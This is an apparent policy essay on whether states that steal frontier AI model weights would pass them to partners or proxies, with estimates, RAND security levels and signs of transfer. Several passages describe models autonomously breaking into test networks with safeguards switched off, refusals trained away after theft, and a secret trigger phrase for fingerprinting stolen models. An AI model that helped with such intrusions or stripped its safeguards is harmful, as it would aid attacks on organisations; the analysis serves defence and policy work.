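The lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief can run a copied model on its own machines, out of the developer's sight, and a laboratory that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it. The known leaks of weights came from people who already had access. Days after Meta gave researchers its LLaMA model in 2023, somebody posted the file online. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the French company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

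### What a model can do to a network

Weights are worth comparing with a hacking tool only if the model can break into networks with little help. The best public test of this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows good security practice and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI had three OpenAI models try to take control of the network's most protected part without human help.

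| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the oldest) | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the run counts, and adds that the fastest run cost about $50 and that AISI had spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate were 78%, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so its true rate under these conditions is probably higher.

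Zorz (2026) lists AISI's caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' standard protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. A real company with a security team watching would be harder to attack, but the test doesn't measure how much harder.

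AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so its results are closer to what a thief could do than to what a paying customer could. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a RAND researcher who has studied model theft, pointed out that the developer's monitoring doesn't apply to someone running a model independently, and that further training can remove the model's built-in refusals.

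According to Zorz, the two Astra models did more than run known tools. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The security company Irregular saw a similar jump in tests on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

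A stolen model of this kind would therefore give a cyber force more of what it needs than any exploit does. Smeets ranked people as the most important element of such a force, and the model does some of the work of exploit writers and operators. It doesn't supply servers that hide the attacker's identity, a reason to choose one victim over another, or an organisation that can use the information collected.

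### Weights beside exploits and designs

| Property | Exploit | Weapon design | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of making a copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| What a partner's use does to the owner's copy | Discovery can end it for everyone | Nothing | Nothing |
| How value fades | Suddenly, when the maker fixes the flaw | Over decades | Over months, as others catch up |
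| How a victim or developer could trace it | Code left on victims' machines | Parts and drawings that match the original | Hard from an attack; easier if someone publishes the model or sells access |
| What the user needs | A skilled hacker and a way to reach the target | Engineers, a factory and years | Data-centre chips, staff to run them and a target |

The weights of a large model fit on ordinary storage, but running the model is harder. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a courier could carry on a single hard drive. To run the model at a useful speed, most of that file has to be held in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy would take about 20 of them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't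 publish the sizes of their models, but the largest are unlikely to be much easier to run.

Twenty chips would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is little for a government, even one that has to buy them through smugglers. For a militia, that cost would be a serious obstacle, as would finding people who can keep the system working. Nevo considered these needs small compared with the cost of training a model, and they are small for a state. Some recipients would have more trouble, as Libya did when it received a bomb design from Khan's network that none of its experts could evaluate. But a model is easier to use than a bomb design because it can generate instructions for its own use and write much of the supporting software.

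A stolen model keeps all of its abilities, unlike an exploit, which stops working once the flaw is gone. But the advantage of having it declines, because rivals and partners soon get something as good. Nevo distinguished thieves who want to lead in AI from those who want to do a particular kind of damage. Those who want to lead will find a copied model out of date fairly soon, although Nevo thought it might still save them years. For those who want to do damage, the appearance of a better model a few months later changes little.

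Exploits written by a stolen model lose their value once discovered, like any others. If a victim detects one that a partner used, the other holders of the weights can no longer rely on it either, but they can use the model to look for another.

Investigators would struggle to trace a stolen model from a victim's network, because they usually connect groups through code they have seen before. A model that writes new tools for each job would leave less familiar code, and the tools might not contain anything that identifies the model. If somebody publishes the stolen model or sells access to it, the developer may be able to test it. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post by Dave Banerjee, suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious model to see whether it reacts. A thief can avoid this test by keeping the model private,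 but one who gives it to a partner has to trust the partner to keep it private too.

### What sharing would cost the thief

In the second section's inequality, the main loss from sharing a hacking tool is that it wears out sooner. With weights that loss is close to zero, but the thief loses something else, because it and the developer are no longer the only ones with the model. The return from sharing also falls over time, since a partner gains little from a stolen model once it can download an equally good one.

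Let *M* be the number of months until the partner could get an equally good model elsewhere, *r* what the partner's use of the model brings the owner each month, and *L* what the owner loses each month because the partner has it too. As before, *B* is the expected cost of blame, including retaliation. Sharing the weights pays when

*M* × (*r* − *L*) > *B*

Suppose *r* is 8 units, *L* is 3 and *B* is 20. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the stolen model is more than four months ahead of the partner's alternatives.

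| Lead over the partner's alternatives | Owner's net result |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | −5 units |
| 6.5 months | +12.5 units |
| 12 months | +40 units |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A state loses little by giving away an old exploit, but old weights are hardly worth sharing, because the partner could download a model just as good and the state would still risk some blame. If a state shared stolen weights at all, it would have the most reason to do so soon after the theft.

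The loss *L* depends on the partner. Russia and China hack each other, as do Russia and Iran, and a model that can move through a well-built network would help with that. If *L* is larger than *r*, sharing isn't worthwhile, however long the lead. A small ally that depends on the owner is safer in this respect, though it may offer less in return.

The consequences of being caught could also be worse than for an exploit. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put sanctions "on the table" for Chinese companies that had only distilled American models (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). A government that had stolen the weights and given them to a country at war with the United States would have to expect a stronger response. Banerjee adds that laboratories would tighten their security after a theft became known, so the thief might not get a second chance, though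 he also suspects that thieves would have many chances. As with stolen documents, the recipient's behaviour could reveal the theft.

### Handing over the file or lending access

A state that has decided to help a partner can hand over the model file, or keep the file and give the partner a login. If it hands over the file, the partner can run the model in secret, retrain it, copy it and pass it on, and the state can't take it back. If it keeps the file, it can refuse a request, limit the partner to certain targets, or cut off access after a quarrel.

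Every extra holder also brings more people who could leak the file. The Mistral leak, for example, happened at a customer. In Nevo's illustration, 50 employees of a laboratory can read the weights, and each is 98% certain not to leak them. The chance that none of them does is only about 37%. If a partner gives another 50 equally reliable people access, the chance falls to about 13%. This calculation assumes that people's decisions are independent, which they aren't, and security measures can stop some leaks, but a copy in a second country still adds risk.

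Hosted access also lets the owner see what the partner is doing. To get useful help, a partner has to tell the model about the network it wants to enter and often show it stolen files. The owner could read all of this, as the KGB could see from the Bulgarians' queries to SOUD which foreigners interested them. This information is part of what the owner gets in return for access, but a partner worried about being watched may refuse and prefer a weaker model on its own machines.

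One company's experience shows that this preference is realistic. When Hugging Face, an American AI company, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands because they looked like an attack. According to Uren, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, which also kept its data private. Iranian or North Korean hackers would have stronger reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse and that keeps their data private.

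Hosting has drawbacks for the owner. The owner has to supply chips, which a state under export controls may not be able to spare. If the partner attacks something the owner would have left alone, the request will have gone through the owner's machines, and a laboratory's records could then prove the owner's involvement, which would otherwise only be suspected.

The owner can also keep the model to itself and give the partner what it produces, such as an exploit for a particular target or a finished intrusion. This is close to NATO's arrangement, in which members volunteer the effects of their cyber operations but keep their tools. A state with a strong stolen model could also replace ordinary exploits quickly and cheaply, so it would lose less by sharing each one. It might then share more exploits with partners while keeping the stolen weights to itself.

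Defenders use such models too, which has the opposite effect. Uren notes that Linux's maintainers disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July, most of them probably found with AI. If software makers fix flaws faster, exploits will stop working sooner, and a stock of them will be worth less to give away.

### What partners can get without a thief

The case for sharing depends heavily on *M*. *M* is kept short because a partner can instead download an open-weight model, use a commercial one through accounts that hide the partner's identity, or distil its own.

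Open-weight models are the simplest source. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that allows anyone to use and modify the model internally. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best American models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June.

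| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, for which the model wrote an exploit that gave full control | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was the first model that anyone can now download to complete the whole attack, succeeding in one of its ten attempts. This came about three months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to do so, in April. Two American models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. A hacker can make up some of the difference by trying again, since with a one-in-ten chance each time, ten attempts succeed at least once about 65% of the time. But on a real network, failed attempts may alert the victim.

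Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Stronger safeguards would not help much after release, since CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap in general abilities is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The longer hacking figures are the relevant ones for comparing weights with exploits.

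State hackers also use commercial AI models. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to state hackers from Iran, Russia, North Korea and China, who had mostly used them for research, translation and simple programming. In January 2025 Google said that, among government-backed hackers, Iranian groups used its Gemini models most and Russian groups used them little. The Iranian group Handala probably also used AI to write one of its wipers. These cases suggest that state hackers want help from AI, but with tasks that a competent programmer could do.

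Disguised accounts are less useful for the work AISI tested. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. About one request in 12 still got through, but a long intrusion requires many risky steps, and each refusal interrupts it and gives the company another chance to notice. Someone who holds the weights avoids both the interruptions and the risk of the company noticing.

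### How much distillation copies

Distillation has moved more American AI ability to China than any known theft. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The companies often went through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

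The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker accusation than saying it ordered them. The section on DeepSeek also has inconsistent dates. The agencies describe copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek's R1, one of the models the copying supposedly helped to train, came out in January of that year. The mistake may be only in the dates, but it makes the details less reliable than the general claim.

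*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, collects figures that Anthropic published. Anthropic attributed more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies and counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba, made in about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts. That is roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, about what a busy office worker might produce, so such accounts are hard to spot one at a time. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

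It is unclear how much the copying helped. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, one of the victims, said that distillation couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance, according to Uren. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate its effect. The Decoder reads Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the allegations. Those results may be weak because a distilled model learns from its source's answers, and American models refuse many hacking requests, so there are few good answers to learn from. If so, distillation is a poor substitute for stolen weights in hacking, the area where weights resemble a hacking tool.

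### Is the remaining gap worth a deal?

Some evidence suggests that partners have little reason to ask for stolen weights because they have substitutes. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap closed when the testers added a cheap harness, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it on task. If that holds more widely, partners would gain more from a better harness than from a better model, and a harness is easy to write or pass on. Most of Iran's destructive operations have hit poorly defended targets, which Kimi K3 can already attack some of the time at a modest cost. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for stolen frontier weights, but doubts that they are worth it while open-weight models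 are only a couple of months behind.

The AISI test points the other way, because the most recent gains are in what open-weight models do worst. In July the best open-weight model couldn't write one fully working exploit in the joint test. By December the newest American models were getting through a network built to keep them out. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model in July, failed at that every time, and an open-weight model six or seven months behind in December would probably fail too. GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's general index in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If that gap holds, an open-weight equivalent would appear around May 2027. It could take longer, because AISI warned in July that open-weight models might not repeat the latest jumps on the same schedule.

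Models that a laboratory hasn't released would extend the lead further. Banerjee thinks these are the ones most worth stealing, especially if they speed up AI research. Laboratories can also hold back discoveries. In early December 2026, according to Faisal, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A government that has been storing intercepted messages it can't read would value such a discovery far more than a model that is somewhat better at programming. It might not need the weights, however, since the discovery could be a much smaller file, and sharing that would be closer to sharing a design.

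The supply of substitutes could also shrink. Uren reports that Beijing is considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, because capable ones are becoming dangerous. If it imposed them, Iran and others would lose their easiest source and have more reason to ask for something better. But a government worried about its own companies' models spreading would be unlikely to freely share a stronger one it had stolen.

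For a proxy that attacks small, badly protected organisations, substitutes for stolen weights are probably good enough. A capable intelligence service with hardened targets would gain from stolen weights, though at the current pace the advantage would last only about half a year after the model's release. The most valuable model to such a partner would be one that no one else had, which is also the model the thief would lose the most by handing over. If the thief shared anything from it, it would more likely share hosted access or the exploits the model produced than the weights.

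## Whom could stolen weights reach, and what would that mean for defenders?

Suppose a Chinese intelligence agency has secretly copied a frontier model's weights. China is the natural example because it has both skilled state hackers and laboratories that could use the weights. The weights could then move to other Chinese organisations, to Russia, to Iran or North Korea, and finally to armed groups. Judging by earlier transfers, some of these steps are much more likely than others.

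### Inside China

Stolen weights would most likely go next to a Chinese laboratory, because it has people who can retrain the model and build on it. The closest precedent is East Germany, where the industrial information the Stasi stole helped most in industries that had nearly caught up with the West. Chinese laboratories are only months behind the American ones, so they should also gain a good deal.

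*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes how a Chinese laboratory could distil a stolen, unreleased American model into smaller, cheaper models of its own, which would partly make up for China's shortage of chips. Distilling from stolen weights would also work better than distilling through disguised accounts, since the laboratory could query the model without limit and train away its refusals first. The weights would be less useful for learning how to build the next model because, as Banerjee points out, they reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it.

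The main obstacle to passing on stolen weights is the need for secrecy. Laboratories publish models, sell to foreigners and employ people who change jobs, and any of these could expose the theft. The agency that stole the weights may also still have access to the developer's network and want to keep it. It would therefore probably give the weights to one trusted team, and give other laboratories only the model's answers as training data. Contractors would more likely get hosted access to the model. But a contractor that stole the weights itself would have them before any agency did, and could look for several buyers, as i-Soon did.

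### From China to Russia

Russia has a clear motive to ask China for stolen weights. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity when Ukrainian drones hit data centres of Sber and Yandex, two of its leading technology companies, in October. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), all three of Yandex's supercomputers probably suffered serious damage, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. In return, Russia could offer what it has learned from fighting in Ukraine, which the FSB believes Chinese spies are already trying to obtain.

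The precedent for China giving Russia a stolen model is weak. The closest case is a former official's claim that China told Russia about the CIA's secret websites, but that was information about a common enemy. Russian intelligence would also have good reason to use the model against Chinese networks.

A deal could also easily fail just because China and Russia disagreed over whether to hand over the weights. China would prefer to keep them and sell Russia access to the model, and Russia's chip shortage also favors this arrangement. But Russian officers would not want Beijing reading their requests, so they would ask for the weights.

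Russia might instead try to steal a model itself. In their interview with the RAND researcher Sella Nevo, Rodriguez and Harris discuss the SolarWinds hack, which experts attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers put backdoors in the systems of 18,000 organisations, targeted more than 200 of them more closely, and went undetected for about 14 months.

### To North Korea and Iran

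Russia is the more likely source, because it owes Iran for drones and North Korea for soldiers. The best precedent is the satellite images that Russia probably shared with Iran in 2026, while keeping control of the satellites. The equivalent with a stolen model would be to run it in Moscow and hand over an exploit or working access to a network.

Giving North Korea or Iran the model file would be much riskier. North Korean hackers have broken into a Russian missile maker, and many of them earn money from crime on the side, so a ransomware gang might soon be using the model. Iran has been at war with the United States, and Washington would probably hold the giver partly responsible for any damage the model did to Americans. If either country got direct use of the model, it would more likely be through hosted access. North Korean hackers already work through Russian internet addresses, so logging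 in to a hosted model would fit the way they operate.

China has less reason to take the risk, because it can let both countries download its open-weight models without losing anything or breaking any rule. Khan's sales suggest that an insider might pass on stolen weights even if the government would not, and North Korea could pay for them with stolen cryptocurrency.

### From Iran to its proxies

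If Iran got a stolen model, it would probably keep the file to itself, as it seems to have done with its best implants. The closest precedent for sharing good tools is UNC1860's control programs, which probably stayed within one ministry.

Iran's motive for sharing a stolen model would be to have somebody else carry out attacks that it could deny. But a militia would struggle to run the model and has little need for it, since open-weight models are good enough for most of its targets. Iran would be more likely to give a militia hosted access than the weights, and most likely to use the model itself and pass on a target or a password.

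### Multiplying the chances

Recipients with limited computing power could still run a stolen model. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, citing data from the research group Epoch AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 11%, measured in gigawatts. Russia has far less, but a single copy of a very large model needs only about 20 data-centre chips, so a shortage mostly limits how many people can use the model at once.

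A partner gains from stolen weights only if the holder passes them on, the partner can run them, and they are still better than the open-weight models anyone can download. Multiplying the chances of these three conditions gives a rough estimate for each link. The ranges are illustrative guesses, informed by the precedents. The last row assumes that Iran already has the weights.

| Link | Holder passes on the file | Recipient can run it | It still beats open models | All three |
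| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese agency to a Chinese laboratory | 50–90% | 90–100% | 60–90% | 27–81% |
| China to Russia | 2–15% | 80–95% | 40–80% | 0.6–11% |
| China or Russia to Iran or North Korea | 1–10% | 50–90% | 40–80% | 0.2–7% |
| Iran to a proxy | 1–5% | 10–50% | 20–60% | 0.02–1.5% |

When one government might pass stolen weights to another, the result depends most on the holder's willingness to share them. For China and Russia, moving that willingness from the bottom of its range to the top multiplies the result by 7.5. Moving the model's lead over open models across its range only doubles the result, and moving the recipient's ability to run the model changes it by a fifth. For a proxy, the ability to run the model matters as much as the holder's willingness.

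Even at the top of the ranges, a proxy has only about a 0.15% chance of getting the file through a series of gifts. That combines a 10% chance that Iran gets the file with a 1.5% chance that a proxy then benefits.

The three chances aren't independent, which probably makes the estimates too high. A state is most willing to share a file when the file is old and least likely to beat the open models. But the table leaves out hosted access and finished exploits, so the chance that a partner gets some benefit from a theft is higher than these figures.

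### Leaks

Each new holder can also lose the file through theft, an insider's sale or a careless upload. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of five holders loses it that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The holders' risks may not be independent. It's quite possible that one intruder is inside several holders' networks, since these governments hack each other so much. Holders might also run the model on the same software and so have the same flaws. If one cause made all five lose the file, the risk would stay at 5%. The risk can't exceed 25%, so the figure that assumes independence is already close to the worst case for five equally careful holders.

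Holders are unlikely to be equally careful, though. If the thief's risk is 5% and one partner's is 20%, the combined risk is 24%, so one careless partner adds about as much risk as four careful ones.

Weak groups could get a frontier model more easily through a leak than as a gift, because a leak needs nobody's consent. If there is a 5% chance that one holder leaks the model, a proxy has a 0.1–1.5% chance of benefiting, using the table's figures for the proxy's ability to run the model and the model's lead over open ones. That chance is at most 0.15% if the proxy relies on China giving the model to Iran and Iran passing it on.

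### RAND's scale of thieves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff.

| Level | Typical attacker | Rough size of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
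| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| 4 | Leading cyber power, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| 5 | Strongest cyber powers, top priority | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

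The security levels match these attacker levels, so a developer at level 3 can probably stop most attackers of levels 1 to 3. In RAND's example of level 3, a laboratory gives staff access to the weights only through software that makes copying them hard, and sets up two independent layers of defence. Level 4 requires four layers and level 5 eight, with the weights on a network cut off from the outside world except when the model is serving customers. The strongest states can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

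RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original scale, renaming its levels "weight security levels", and adds five "insight security levels" for the techniques and know-how behind a model. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn level 5 into a standard that data centres can follow, starting with the measures that take longest to put in place.

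States could also share stolen insights with each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An engineer can explain such a method in a conversation, leaving no file to trace. Only a recipient that trains its own large models could use it, so such transfers matter more between China and Russia than between a state and a militia.

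RAND's scale rates who can steal weights but doesn't cover who might end up with them, and it may be out of date on the cost of an attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to take over the UK AI Security Institute's undefended test network, well within the $1,000 budget of an amateur on RAND's scale. A weak group that received such a model would therefore be stronger than you would expect from its staff and money.

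### Do defences against weaker thieves still help?

Today's leading laboratories reportedly offer at most level 3 protection. One view is that this protects little, because a state could steal the weights anyway and pass them to a criminal gang or militia that could never have broken in. The opposing view is that states mostly keep what they steal, so stopping everyone else removes most of the ways a dangerous group could get the model.

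Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought its level 3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, much of the value of level 3 depends on whether states pass on what they steal.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weaker group has a 40% chance of stealing the weights directly if the developer's security is poor and a 5% chance if it is at level 3. The group can also receive the weights by gift or leak after a state steals them.

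| Chance that a state steals the weights | Chance that they then reach the weaker group | Weaker group gets them, poor security | Weaker group gets them, level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2% | 40% | 6% |
| 30% | 50% | 49% | 19% |
| 90% | 2% | 41% | 7% |
| 90% | 50% | 67% | 48% |

Level 3 cuts the weaker group's chance by about 34 percentage points when states rarely pass weights on, and by 19 points in the worst case, where states usually steal the weights and the weights often spread further. The precedents suggest that transfers to weak groups are rare, so the first and third rows are probably closer to the truth. Level 3 defences are therefore well worth having against gangs and militias, though they do little about what the state that stole the model does with it.

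Delaying a theft helps whether or not states share stolen weights. In the previous section's example, passing on weights was worth the risk only if the model was more than four months ahead of what the partner could download. If a model starts with a lead of 6.5 months, delaying the theft by three months cuts the lead to 3.5 months, too little for sharing to be worth the risk. An unreleased model with a longer lead would need a longer delay.

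Defenders can also use the time before a theft to fix flaws that a stolen model could otherwise exploit. After Anthropic found in April that its Claude Mythos model could discover unknown software flaws, it held back the model and let selected organisations use it to secure their systems. The project has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

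### What could hold a state back

States are probably restrained most by the fear that a partner would use the model against them, and this fear restrains them even without an agreement. A state can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and giving the partner remote access, so the fear affects how a state helps more than whether it helps.

Sanctions would restrain China more than Russia, Iran or North Korea, which are already under heavy sanctions and have much less to lose. The US Treasury has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser American chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September. Stealing model weights and passing them to Iran would badly damage China's effort to get those controls loosened.

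During the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping strong AI models away from non-state groups (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is a vaguer commitment.

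It is unclear what became of the idea. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials announced plans for a line to report incidents. In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A news report on the speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), doesn't mention non-state groups. After the Shenzhen meeting later that month, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

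A protocol on non-state groups, even if it worked, would not cover most of the links, because Russia, Iran and North Korea are states. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has proposed that Washington and Beijing agree on red lines that include model theft and use by third parties, which would come much closer to covering them. MacCarthy and Schonander think such an agreement is too ambitious at present. They prefer that each side take precautions for its own reasons and tell the other about them.

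That might be enough for gangs and militias, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep a powerful hacking model away from criminals, whatever Washington does. But a promise not to pass one to other governments would require Beijing to give up something it might want to do, and such a promise is hard to check.

### Signs of a transfer

Outsiders would have to infer most transfers from indirect evidence, and each sign has other possible explanations.

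| Sign | What else could produce it |
| --- | --- |
| A model that the partner sells or publishes reacts to the developer's secret phrase | The partner stole the model itself, or found a leaked copy |
| The partner's hackers suddenly write exploits that no open-weight model can | New staff, a purchase from a broker, or a disguised account with an American company |
| The partner's hackers stop using American models | They have switched to open-weight models or become better at hiding |
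| The partner's hackers keep connecting to a data centre in the suspected giver's country | Ordinary rented servers |
| Data-centre chips or foreign engineers arrive at one of the partner's intelligence sites | The partner's own AI programme |
| Documents, a defector or an indictment describe the deal | Forgery, or a witness with reasons to shade the story |

Only the secret phrase identifies the model, and even that wouldn't show who handed over the file. The other signs are stronger evidence when they appear together, for instance if a partner's hackers improve sharply and drop their American accounts in the same month.

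A jump in a partner's skill soon after a known theft is suspicious, but a similar jump eight months later may only mean that the partner has downloaded a newer open-weight model. Investigators therefore have about half a year in which the partner's behaviour can be useful evidence of a transfer. Symantec and Check Point took years to publish their findings on copied American tools, so outsiders would probably learn of a transfer only after the model had lost most of its lead.
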